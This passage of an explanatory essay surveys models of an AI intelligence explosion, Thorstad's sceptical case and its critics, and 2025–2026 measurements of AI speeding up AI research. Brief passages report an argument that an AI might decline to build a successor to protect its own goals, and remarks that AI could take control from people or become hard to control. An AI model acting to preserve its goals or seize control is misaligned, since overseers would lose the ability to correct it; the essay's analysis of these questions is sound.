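|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.72 | infinite |
| 20 | 4.00 | 7.39 | – |

When r is below 1, A keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. When r is exactly 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time, here about seven years. When r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the growth is singular.

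With r = 2, the solution is A = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.1t), where t is time in years. At t = 10 the denominator is zero, so A is infinite. The first doubling takes five years, the second two and a half, and the third one and a quarter.

The blow-up date is very sensitive to r. In this example it is 1 ÷ (k × (r − 1)) years after the start. A would become infinite after 50 years if r were 1.2 instead of 2, and after 1,000 years if r were 1.01. So an r above 1 doesn't by itself mean that anything dramatic is about to happen.

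Ord notes that this equation makes singular growth look more common than it is, because it has no case between exponential and singular growth. Suppose A is the number of AI researchers, and each researcher's productivity rises slowly as their numbers grow, in proportion to log A. The speed of progress is then proportional to A × log A. If the population started at 10 and the constant were 1, it would reach about 520 after one unit of time, 24 million after two and 10^20 after three, but it would never become infinite.

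Kurzweil preferred this kind of growth. Although his name is closely tied to the singularity, he thought it hard to explain how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

### When AI supplies the researchers

Whether r could be above 1 depends on how research works. The economist Charles Jones proposed an equation in 1995 for the growth of technology in general:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

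L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for crowding, where twice as many researchers get less than twice as much done because they duplicate one another's work and spend time coordinating. The exponent β, which is greater than 0, allows for ideas becoming harder to find as people use up the easy ones.

If the number of researchers stays fixed, the exponent on A is 1 − β, which is below 1, so technology grows more slowly than exponentially. Jones thought technology had still grown exponentially because the population had too.

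AI could change this by supplying the researchers. Suppose that AI can do research as well as people can, and let A be its computational efficiency, so that doubling A lets the same computers do twice as much research work. If C is the amount of computing power, the workforce L is C × A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If computing power stays roughly constant, this is the earlier growth equation with r = 1 + λ − β. So r is above 1 whenever λ is greater than β, that is, whenever the extra researchers more than make up for ideas becoming harder to find.

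For example, suppose λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5. Each time efficiency doubles, the AI workforce doubles too and does about 1.62 (2^0.7) times as much work. But a given percentage improvement now takes about 1.41 (2^0.5) times as much work. Progress in percentage terms is therefore about 15 per cent faster after each doubling, and r is 1.2. If the values were swapped, r would be 0.8 and progress would gradually slow. These values are invented, and the real ones are difficult to estimate.

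In this model, the AI researchers grow in number but get no better at research. Ord therefore calls the result a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion. He considers it something like a lower bound, since the AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

Adding more automated researchers may not be enough, though. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that a model of this kind implies that enough first-year computer-science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, one of the field's leading researchers. In its own model, gains in efficiency act like adding more automated researchers, while gains in capability increase the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.

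### Solomonoff's shrinking doublings

The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff modelled an intelligence explosion driven by AI labour in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), long before economists took up the subject. He also set out milestones for the field, which a later transcriber reads as putting AGI between 2022 and 2076.

His model is the original version of Yudkowsky's calculation, in which AI systems take over the work of making computers faster. Successive doublings of speed take two years, one year, half a year and so on, so computing speed would become infinite after four years.

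Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and distinguishes it from an intelligence explosion, because a machine that merely thinks faster isn't more intelligent in his sense. The two could happen together. If every generation of machines were twice as fast as the last and also 10 per cent more intelligent, speed and intelligence would both pass every finite level within the same four years.

The tenth doubling in Solomonoff's series takes about a day and a half, and the twentieth takes two minutes. In those two minutes, the AI systems would have to design a faster chip, manufacture it and move themselves onto it.

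### Improvement in rounds

The growth equation hides this problem because it treats improvement as continuous, as if every gain in capability immediately helped to produce the next. But AI improves in rounds, because its developers, human or artificial, have to design and train a successor before it can help with anything. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time.

He compares this to a microphone placed too close to a speaker. The sound gets louder each time it goes round the loop, but it takes time to travel through the air. If the microphone were 30 metres away, the volume would rise in steps about a tenth of a second long. Such short steps hardly matter, but a round of AI development can take months or years.

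If every round takes the same time, singular growth is impossible, because only finitely many rounds can happen before any given date and each adds a finite amount to A. Growth can still be very fast. If the gain in each round is the square of the current capability, which corresponds to r = 2, the sequence starting from 1 is 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, and the next two numbers are more than 3 million and more than 10 trillion. If improvement were continuous, the same rule would make A infinite after the time of a single round.

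Capability can become infinite by some date only if infinitely many rounds fit in before it. Ord proves that singular growth happens if, and only if, two conditions are both met:

- The generation time shrinks towards zero so quickly that all the rounds together take a finite time. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the ancient Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involved infinitely many steps.
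- The gains add up to more than any finite amount. Ord calls this the boundlessness condition.

Rounds can keep getting shorter without meeting the Zeno condition. If the first round takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, the rounds become arbitrarily short, but their total length has no limit. Filling ten years would take more than 12,000 rounds, and any longer period would also contain a finite number. If the rounds instead took a year, a quarter of a year, a ninth of a year and so on, infinitely many would fit into about 20 months. The roboticist Hans Moravec noticed this difference when refining Solomonoff's model. He found that a singularity would occur if machine speed grew with the square of the number of generations, but not if it grew only in proportion to that number.

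Doing very well on one condition can't make up for failing the other. Ord imagines a process that multiplies A by 2^A in every round, with rounds that last one year, then half a year, then a third of a year and so on. Growth per round is almost unimaginably fast, but A never becomes infinite. A second process adds 1 to A in the first round, then ½, then ⅓ and so on. If its rounds shrink very slightly faster than those of the first process, A does become infinite, although this could take about a century if the first round lasts a year.

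Forecasters who track only how quickly AI capabilities double cannot tell whether the rounds of improvement are getting shorter. In the sequence 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, capability doubles once in the first round and more than five times in the fourth, so the doubling time shrinks towards zero even though every round is equally long. Ord therefore suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times, meaning how long each round takes. He also warns that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out singular growth, because whether growth is singular depends on how the process would behave all the way to infinity.

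### Software, chip design and chip production

Generation times depend heavily on what the AI is improving. The software feedback loop is the fastest of the three that Forethought describes.

Some rounds of software improvement can take seconds, as when an AI system rewrites its own scaffold, the program that organises its work and gives it tools. But a scaffold is only a small part of what makes a system good at research, and Ord expects the improvements to run out quickly if the model inside stays the same. Improving how developers train the model could achieve much more, but each round takes months.

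The software loop might move so quickly because it needs no new factories. But researchers also need computing power for experiments and data for training models, as *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out. If neither grows, shortages of both could hold back even a rapidly expanding workforce.

In the second loop, AI systems could design better chips for existing factories to make, and the new chips would run more AI systems, or faster ones. However good the AI systems were at design, they would have to wait for a factory to produce each new chip before benefiting from it.

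In the third loop, AI improves chip production by inventing better manufacturing equipment or building more factories. This could relieve the shortage of computing power that limits the software loop, but it is the slowest of the three. Ord estimates, for example, that developing a replacement for extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest circuits on today's chips, would take decades. Very capable AI might greatly shorten this, but engineers would still have to build and test physical machines.

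Money connects the three loops. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that more productive AI raises economic output, which can pay for more computing power and data.

### The phases of an explosion

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times could fall all the way to zero. If they stop falling at some minimum, and each round still improves AI by about the same percentage, he expects an explosion to go through the following phases:

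1. Human researchers do all the work, and AI improves exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more and more of the research, so the rounds get shorter. Growth is super-exponential, because the growth rate itself is rising.
3. The rounds can't get any shorter. AI improves exponentially again, but now at the pace of machines.
4. Capability approaches a ceiling, and growth levels off.

Suppose, for example, that the first round takes a year, each later round is 10 per cent shorter than the one before, and every round makes AI 20 per cent more capable. If the rounds kept shrinking for ever, capability would become infinite after ten years. Now suppose that no round can take less than a month. The rounds reach this minimum after about nine years, when AI is roughly 80 times as capable as at the start. After that there are 12 rounds a year, so AI becomes nearly nine times as capable every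 year, compared with 20 per cent more capable in the first year. Capability never becomes infinite, but until the rounds reach the minimum, it grows just as it does in the first case.

Several different ceilings could bring about the last phase:

- Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to learn about the world, and it couldn't predict chaotic systems far ahead.
- Energy and matter are limited. The solar system has one star out of about 200 billion in the galaxy, and expanding beyond it would be slow.
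- The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
- The best possible neural network may fall far short of the best possible use of the same computing power.
- Training data may lack information about some subjects, especially knowledge that people can't put into words.
- The process may stall before any of these, because of some limitation in the AI that started it.

An explosion could therefore end well below the limits of intelligence. Ord warns against assuming that the resulting system would be perfectly rational or know everything. Explosions that began with different systems might also end at different levels of intelligence.

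### Explosive growth without infinity

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* defines an intelligence explosion as AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time, though the usual sense of the term doesn't require infinity. An explosion in the strict sense is very unlikely, and Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite. The paper uses a separate term, self-sustaining acceleration, for the case where AI systems can keep speeding up AI progress without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs.

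Some measures of an AI system could reach infinity without its abilities changing much. For example, engineers often measure reliability by the average time a machine runs between failures. If an AI system stopped making mistakes at some task, this average would become infinite, but the system would only have improved from nearly perfect to perfect at that task. It might still be unable to do many things that people can.

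Finite growth could still transform the world. Suppose AI became 10 per cent more capable in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the month after. If this pattern continued, it would never produce a singularity, but after a year AI would be about 310 times as capable as at the start.

Even a constant speed-up could be enough. If AI made AI research ten times as fast and the pace then held steady, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old rate. A government that took two years to pass a law would be regulating systems 20 years more advanced, at the old rate, than those it set out to regulate. A company three months ahead of its rivals would have a lead that used to take two and a half years to build.

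## Why sceptics think an intelligence explosion is unlikely

Most of the sceptics discussed so far doubt that AI will reach human level at all. The philosopher David Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that it will come close. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he argues that an intelligence explosion is still improbable, because its defenders assume a kind of growth they haven't given us good reason to expect.

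He attacks a strong version of the hypothesis, in which the acceleration continues until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Some defenders envisage a machine 100 to 1,000 times above the human level. Ordinary exponential growth would usually take a long time to reach that level. At 2 per cent a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years, and even with a doubling every two years it takes 20. In Bostrom's example of singular growth, intelligence doubles in the first seven and a half months and is a thousand times higher within 18 months.

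### The burden of proof

Thorstad thinks growth like this would be extraordinary, meaning improbable before we look at the arguments for it. Showing that it is physically possible, or offering a few suggestive considerations, is therefore not enough. He thinks we should consider an intelligence explosion unlikely until someone produces a strong argument for it.

A commenter under *Summary*, a forum post about Thorstad's paper, replies that accelerating growth is one of the more robust patterns in world history. For example, Ord describes a study in which the economist Michael Kremer found that the human population's growth rate had risen roughly in proportion to its size over the last million years. The commenter thinks that if this pattern continued, a large increase in machine intelligence would be a fairly boring part of it.

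This makes an explosion only slightly less extraordinary. The acceleration Kremer found took a million years, while the one in Bostrom's example takes 18 months. The commenter also accepts that explosive economic growth would not by itself imply an intelligence explosion.

### When ideas get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The first fish are easy to catch, but the ones that remain are deeper and warier. Similarly, researchers make the easy discoveries first, so research productivity falls, meaning that the same amount of effort produces less progress.

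He gives examples from drug and agricultural research. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s they approved fewer than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent.

The most relevant example is computer chips. Thorstad cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that semiconductor research productivity fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Moore's law held over this period only because companies devoted vastly more labour and money to research.

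Thorstad thinks ideas become harder to find because of the nature of the problems being studied, so AI systems doing research would face the same difficulty as human scientists. He agrees that they might have some advantages, such as being able to master a huge body of existing knowledge, which takes human scientists longer and longer.

He is probably right about that, but, as in Jones's model, an explosion could still happen if the supply of research grew faster. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, it doubled 21 or 22 times between 1971 and 2014. Bloom and colleagues' roughly 18-fold increase in research therefore means that each doubling took only about 14 per cent more research than the one before.

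Suppose, as Solomonoff did, that AI systems do all the research, and that doubling the transistors doubles the research they can do. Each doubling also raises the research needed for the next one by 14 per cent. Solomonoff's series ignored this growing difficulty and fitted infinitely many doublings into four years. Including it would extend the total to about four years and eight months.

This calculation is very generous to AI, because it assumes that a chip exists as soon as someone has designed it. But it does mean that an eighteen-fold fall in research productivity would hardly delay an explosion if chips required only research. Thorstad warns that even a slow decline in productivity becomes very large when it compounds over many cycles of self-improvement, but the AI workforce would compound over the same cycles.

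A sceptic can still deny that doubling computing power would double the amount of research done. *Rebooting the singularity*, a reply to Thorstad and other sceptics by Tom Davidson of Forethought and a co-author, uses a model that assumes by default that the number of AI researchers rises in step with computing power. In the discussion of the reply, one critic objected that copies of an AI system are identical, so a company's AI staff would all have the same biases and blind spots.

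Davidson's co-author answered by imagining a researcher called Ava, one of the best at a leading AI company. As the company hires more engineers, it increasingly has to settle for less talented people. Copying Ava would avoid this problem, and the copies could retrain and develop their own ideas. The critic agreed that a few copies of Ava might raise output roughly in proportion, but expected each further copy to add less.

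In the chip example, the benefit of adding AI researchers could shrink a great deal and the doublings would still keep getting faster. Twice as many researchers would need to do only 15 per cent more work. Nobody knows whether this holds for AI research in general, where ideas may be getting harder to find at a different rate.

### Bottlenecks

Chips also require factories, materials and electricity, and AI models require training runs and experiments. Thorstad argues that a single step that nobody can speed up is enough to hold back the whole process. He takes the mathematics from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. If steps that account for a share p of the original time become s times faster, the whole process becomes

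1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

times faster. Suppose that AI can speed up steps that account for nine-tenths of the time. If it makes them ten times faster, the whole process becomes about five times faster. If it makes them a hundred times faster, the whole process becomes about nine times faster. Even if those steps took no time at all, the remaining tenth would still take as long as before, so the process could never become more than ten times faster. To become a thousand times faster, it would need steps accounting for at least 99.9 per cent of the time to speed up.

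Thorstad expects bottlenecks in software as well as hardware. Computer scientists have worked on search algorithms and neural networks for decades, and if the best versions are already close to the best possible, AI will have little left to improve. AI might speed up the mining, factory building and power generation that hardware depends on, but he finds it implausible that AI could make each thousands of times more efficient overnight.

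This is probably the best sceptical argument against the most extreme scenarios, in which an AI system becomes superintelligent in days, but it is much weaker against slower ones. In his summary, Thorstad writes that one bottleneck would be enough to "halt" an intelligence explosion, but he shows only that it would limit the speed. A company that developed a new model every ten months, and could shorten everything except a one-month training run, could still develop models up to ten times as fast.

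The formula also assumes that the list of steps stays the same. Faster typewriters could not make letters arrive much sooner, because the post was the bottleneck, but email made the post unnecessary. AI researchers might likewise replace some slow experiments with simulations, or find ways of training models that need less data. It is doubtful, however, that they could do this for every slow step, as a very fast explosion would require.

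### Physical limits

Thorstad next argues that every growing process eventually runs out of resources or reaches a limit set by the laws of physics, and he uses Moore's law as a warning. Engineers packed more transistors into the same area until the energy passing through the circuits risked overheating them. New factories now cost billions of dollars. The best transistors he describes are about ten times as wide as a typical atom, so they are hard to make, and quantum effects may interfere with them.

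These are good reasons to expect transistors to stop shrinking, but weaker reasons to expect AI to stop improving, because companies can also improve AI by buying more chips or developing better software. Defenders of the intelligence explosion can accept that limits exist. They disagree with sceptics about whether those limits are slightly or far above human intelligence.

Nothing in Thorstad's paper suggests that the physical limits on intelligence are just above the human level. The human brain runs on about 20 watts and has to fit through a birth canal, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had reached the physical maximum. Thorstad says his arguments don't show that an intelligence explosion is physically impossible. He thinks engineers may find ways round some of the limits, but that progress will slow while they look.

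### Choosing a scale for intelligence

Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it, so continued gains in computer speed and memory may not make machine intelligence grow exponentially. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many. If intelligence had kept pace, computers would have become 33 million times as intelligent over those 50 years, and he doubts that many people believe this.

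Thorstad also cites Neil Thompson and colleagues' survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. In each field, researchers used exponentially more computing power over time, but performance improved only linearly. Thorstad challenges defenders of the intelligence explosion to find a plausible measure of performance that has consistently grown exponentially, and says nobody has.

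For chess and Go, this result depends on how people measure skill. Players have Elo ratings, and Ord points out that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, the player's odds of winning. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10:1. Suppose a program's rating rises by 400 points a decade, from 2,000 to 2,800. Its rating grows linearly, but its odds of beating an opponent who stays at 2,000 grow exponentially, from 1:1 to 10:1 to 100:1.

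Weather forecasting is similar. Small errors in a forecast grow very quickly, so accuracy must improve by a large factor for each extra day of useful prediction. When the number of days grows linearly, the model may therefore be improving exponentially.

Ord's point doesn't show that AI is progressing exponentially, because nobody has shown that the odds of winning measure ability better than their logarithm does. Sceptics can use the point just as easily. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), the AI researcher Toby Walsh used the same observation to argue against the singularity, since growth that looks explosive on one scale may look ordinary on another. A thousandfold improvement in the odds equals 1,200 Elo points, roughly the gap between a decent club player and the world champion. A machine could have that very large lead over us without obviously having godlike powers.

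Switching between a quantity and its logarithm cannot create or remove singular growth, because if the quantity goes to infinity on a certain date, its logarithm does too. For finite growth, however, the claim that a machine will be "a thousand times more intelligent" than a person has no clear meaning until someone chooses a scale and justifies it, as Thorstad rightly demands.

Defenders can avoid the problem by measuring research instead of intelligence. The commenter who appealed to long-run growth thinks the best arguments for an explosion are about the cost of research labour. If AI can do a researcher's year of work cheaply enough, it could do orders of magnitude more intellectual work than people do, whatever scale we use for intelligence.

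Thorstad's evidence concerns how much better a system gets at one task when it has more computing power. But a company with ten times as many chips could instead run ten copies of the same system on ten different tasks, and get about ten times as much work done without any copy being more intelligent. More copies would not help with every task, since even a huge number of first-year students might not be able to do the work of one exceptional researcher like Alec Radford.

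### Thorstad against Chalmers and Bostrom

Thorstad also aims to show that the leading arguments for an explosion are too weak to overcome these doubts. Chalmers's argument relies on his proportionality thesis, which ties the ability to design intelligent systems to intelligence. He supports the thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He says the difference in their design abilities was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer, while the average person designed nothing of importance.

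Thorstad objects that the example comes from a single moment at the beginning of computing, when all the easy discoveries were still available, so it does not show whether the thesis would still hold after many rounds of self-improvement. Thorstad also argues that Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was, but they could not have designed a computer.

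Chalmers could restate everything in terms of design ability, but Turing's machines had no obvious ability to design anything, and the gap between Turing and an average person doesn't look small. The example would therefore still provide almost no evidence for the proportionality thesis, though the thesis could still be true.

Bostrom argues that recalcitrance, the difficulty of making a system more intelligent, could stay low for long enough to produce an explosion. Thorstad considers three of Bostrom's scenarios plausible but over-interpreted. Two are the gains from more reading and more hardware described earlier. The third is that programmers might quickly find ways to simplify the first brain emulation and run it faster.

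All of these would probably improve an AI system, but Thorstad sees no reason to think the improvements would be large enough, or continue for long enough, to produce superintelligence. For example, Bostrom imagines an AI that absorbs the whole Library of Congress, but Thorstad notes that humanity already has that library and its benefits have been limited. Bostrom also suggests that one clever software insight might be enough, or that a system might start improving rapidly once its general reasoning was good enough. Thorstad replies that these suggestions restate the hypothesis without giving evidence for it.

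Thorstad also accuses Bostrom of misreading history. In his example of singular growth, Bostrom assumes that a system's capability doubles every 18 months under roughly constant effort. He says this would be roughly in line with Moore's law and advances in software. If constant effort had produced exponential growth, each unit of improvement must have become easier as the system became more capable. But effort rose eighteen-fold, and Thorstad concludes that recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the system, has been rising.

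Thorstad is right that the effort needed to *double* the number of transistors rose eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, but his conclusion does not follow for the chips themselves. The later doublings added about 3 million times as many transistors as the early ones, so the effort needed to add *one more* transistor fell by a factor of more than 100,000. Bostrom defines recalcitrance as the effort needed for one more unit of improvement, so recalcitrance measured in transistors fell almost as steeply as he assumed.

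Thorstad's argument that intelligence has become harder to increase therefore has to rely on his claim that it grows much more slowly than computing power. That claim depends on the choice of scale, so his objection to Bostrom depends more on his other arguments than it appears to.

### Walsh, Chollet and Yudkowsky

Walsh also argues that people who expect a singularity confuse having the intelligence to do a task with being able to improve that intelligence. A chess program can beat every human player without being able to write a better chess program. He considers this one of the strongest objections. Like Chalmers, he also points out that ever-smaller gains may add up to a limited total.

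Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replies to Walsh by citing Chalmers's argument that small improvements add up over many generations. This is a weak reply because the argument assumes the proportionality thesis, which Walsh denies. A better reply is that AI research is itself a task, and a system that became good at it would have the ability that a chess program lacks, though it might still run into diminishing returns.

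In a 2017 essay, Chollet argued that intelligence depends on environment as well as on the brain. A person raised without language or other people would never become an engineer, however good her brain. Most of our ability to solve problems comes from books, tools and institutions that other people created, and no individual could build an advanced AI system alone. Chollet concluded that improving only an AI's "brain" would not set off an intelligence explosion, because the rest of civilisation would also have to improve.

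The environment clearly matters, but so does the brain, since a chimpanzee raised in a human home does not learn algebra. AI systems also have access to much of our environment already, because they train on our books and can use our software. Chollet's argument is strongest against an isolated machine that improves itself, and weaker against an AI company whose systems work with researchers, laboratories and customers.

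In 2013, Yudkowsky used human evolution to argue the opposite. Our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size over a few million years. Brains need a lot of energy, and large heads make birth dangerous, so natural selection would not have kept favouring bigger brains if the benefits had fallen off sharply. Yudkowsky inferred that improvements to a mind kept bringing substantial benefits all the way from apes to humans.

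This is better evidence than the story about Turing because it covers a long series of improvements. But both cover a limited range, and the returns could start to diminish just above the human level. Evolution rewards survival and reproduction, so a slightly cleverer ape may have benefited by outwitting its rivals without being much better at anything resembling research.

AI systems might also not want to improve themselves. In a review of arguments about AI risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describe an argument by the legal scholar Peter Salib that a system unable to control the goals of an improved successor might see it as a threat, for much the same reasons that people do. This might deter a system that acted on its own initiative, but its developers would usually make the decision, and they face strong competition and may not share its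 worries. Some improvements, such as running the same system on faster chips, would also carry little risk of changing its goals.

### Unproven or refuted

Thorstad softened his criticism of the growth assumptions behind the hypothesis, calling them "implausible" in the abstract of his 2022 draft but "undersupported" in the published version. He still says in the published paper that the falsity of the hypothesis "should be uncontroversial", which is much stronger than saying that nobody has proved it.

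His arguments better support the more cautious wording. His objections to Chalmers are convincing, and he is right that most of Bostrom's scenarios are possibilities rather than reasons to expect an explosion. These points and the argument from bottlenecks make it reasonable to think a sudden leap to superintelligence is unlikely. But none of his five reasons rules out an explosion. Ideas can get harder to find while research speeds up, and the evidence that intelligence grows slowly depends on a disputed scale.

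In another 2012 critique, Selmer Bringsjord, whose argument about the limits of computation came up earlier, and two colleagues wrote that people who believe in the singularity do so on faith, because neither logic nor observation supports the belief. They did not claim, however, that the singularity would never happen.

Davidson and his co-author try to save the hypothesis by separating a strong version from a weak one, which they argue is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. The talk abstract *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly calls the most extreme scenarios "highly improbable" but says it is credible that self-improvement could quickly change AI systems' abilities in important ways.

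A sceptic can object that this changes the subject. In the discussion under *Summary*, one person asked why the growth would have to last long, since a few days might be enough to take control from people. The answer was that accelerating growth that soon stops may resemble the growth of the world's population between 1800 and 2000, which was impressive but hardly a break in history.

That is a fair reason not to call every speed-up a singularity, but smaller speed-ups still deserve attention, because AI would not need to become a thousand times more intelligent than people to be hard to control. Millions of copies of systems somewhat better than us at research and strategy might be enough. Thorstad argues that anyone who makes this case has to show in detail how such systems could cause a catastrophe, without relying on the almost unlimited powers that superintelligence would supposedly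 have.

His scepticism also matters to people who hope to be uploaded. Someone who expects superintelligence soon might pay to have her brain preserved because she assumes machines will work out how to revive or emulate her within a few decades. If progress is slower, she has to trust a company to keep her brain intact for much longer, and the company may go out of business first.

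## What measurements of AI research show so far

Much of the evidence for and against an intelligence explosion comes from other fields, such as computer chips, drugs and chess. But AI companies now use AI in their own research, so economists can start to measure the feedback loop directly. Some feedback loop clearly exists, because AI systems write much of the code for their successors. It is much less clear whether the loop is strong enough to keep speeding up progress without ever more people and chips.

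### The returns to software research

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, consider what would happen if AI took over all software research while the number of chips stayed fixed. The outcome depends mainly on r, the number of times AI software doubles in effectiveness each time the total work put into it doubles. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. Their r is roughly λ ÷ β in Jones's terms. It differs from the exponent r in Ord's growth equation, though 1 is the dividing line for both.

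Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes a month. If r is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows, but software still becomes about 30 times better in under a year. If r is 3, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and they keep getting shorter until r falls.

We can estimate r before AI takes over research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. For example, the typical algorithm for large problems became about 28 per cent more efficient each year over several decades, while the number of American programmers and computer-science graduates grew by about 7 per cent a year. This suggests an r of about 4, though the comparison is very crude. The research group Epoch AI made more careful estimates for particular fields. For image recognition, it used the number of researchers to measure effort.

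| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a method of optimisation | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, by amount of training data needed | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logical formulas | 3.5 |

Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant of these to today's AI, but the plausible range for it is 0.8 to 2.4. At 0.8, each doubling would take about 19 per cent longer than the last, and at 2.4 it would take a third less time. So even this estimate is too uncertain to show whether progress would speed up or slow down.

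Eth and Davidson then adjust the figures. They think r might be twice as high once we count improvements made after training, such as better tools for the model, and perhaps twice as high again once we count new abilities. This gives a range of about 1 to 4. They lower it to about 0.5 to 2 because past researchers had growing computing power to test their ideas, which would not be true in a software-only explosion. These adjustments are educated guesses, and they affect the answer about as much as the measurements do.

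There is some evidence that the downward adjustment matters. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate by Gundlach and colleagues that the algorithms for a model's initial training improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If many new algorithms help only in larger training runs, a company that could not get more chips would soon benefit less from inventing them.

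Later estimates have not narrowed the range much. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate r for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models, and their estimates again fall on both sides of 1. They warn that the available measures of research effort and progress are very imperfect. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, model the explosion in more detail, but they say that their paper and Eth and Davidson's both draw heavily on the same 2024 estimates. The two papers are therefore not independent evidence that r is high.

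### Whether researchers can replace computing power

Even a high r would not be enough if AI researchers had to wait for chips to test their ideas. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily companies can replace computing power with research labour. They collected 27 observations of staff, wages, chip prices and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year.

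Researchers have estimated the elasticity of substitution, which measures how strongly companies change their mix of computing power and staff when relative prices change. If it is above 1, the two are substitutes, so many more AI researchers could partly make up for a fixed supply of chips. If it is near zero, adding researchers without adding chips would achieve almost nothing, like adding taxi drivers without adding taxis.

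Whitfill and Wu got both answers, depending on how they measured computing. Using raw computing power, they estimated that the elasticity of substitution between computing and labor was 2.58. At that value, if wages doubled relative to the price of computing, a company would use about six times as much computing power per employee. When they instead counted how many experiments a company could run on models near the size of its best ones, the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

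The results differ because, relative to wages, calculations became much cheaper while experiments near the frontier became more expensive. Companies bought so many more calculations that computing took a growing share of their spending, which looks like companies replacing people with chips. Experiments became more expensive because the best models grew faster than the price of calculations fell. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on them, as they would if their researchers could not do without experiments.

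Neither result is very reliable. The estimate based on raw computing power changed completely once Whitfill and Wu accounted for the size of the best models, which should not have happened if raw computing power were the right measure. For the experiment figures, they did not know how much computing power each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. In effect, they assumed that the number of possible frontier experiments never changed, so the data provide little evidence about how companies trade off experiments against staff.

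*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a later estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went on experiments and 10 per cent on final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

The disagreement matters because, in Whitfill and Wu's model, an elasticity below 1 would almost rule out an explosion driven by software alone. It could happen only if ideas became so much easier to find that even a fixed number of human researchers would make ever faster progress, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

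Eth and Davidson think researchers might avoid the bottleneck by running smaller experiments. For instance, OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. How many research questions smaller experiments can answer is unclear. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, from October 2026, deliberately leaves these bottlenecks out of its model.

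### What AI companies report about themselves

AI companies have much better data than outsiders, but they choose what to publish. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervise this work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the figure is partly based on Claude's assessment of its own role.

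Other self-reported figures have risen steeply too. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review of all this code has become the constraint. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* collects several more:

- Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
- In Anthropic's tests of decisions about what to do next in a research project, its Mythos Preview model beat human researchers 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for its models from 2025.
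- The share of OpenAI's research computing that went on internal coding assistants grew a hundredfold in the six months to July 2026.

The effect on the overall pace of research seems to be much smaller. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic says AI has made its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, Anthropic also reports no sustained doubling of the pace due to AI.

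These figures are compatible, because writing code is only part of research. If coding used to take 40 per cent of a project's time and now took none, the project would finish only about 1.7 times as fast. Engineers may also merge more code because it has become easier to write, without making more progress.

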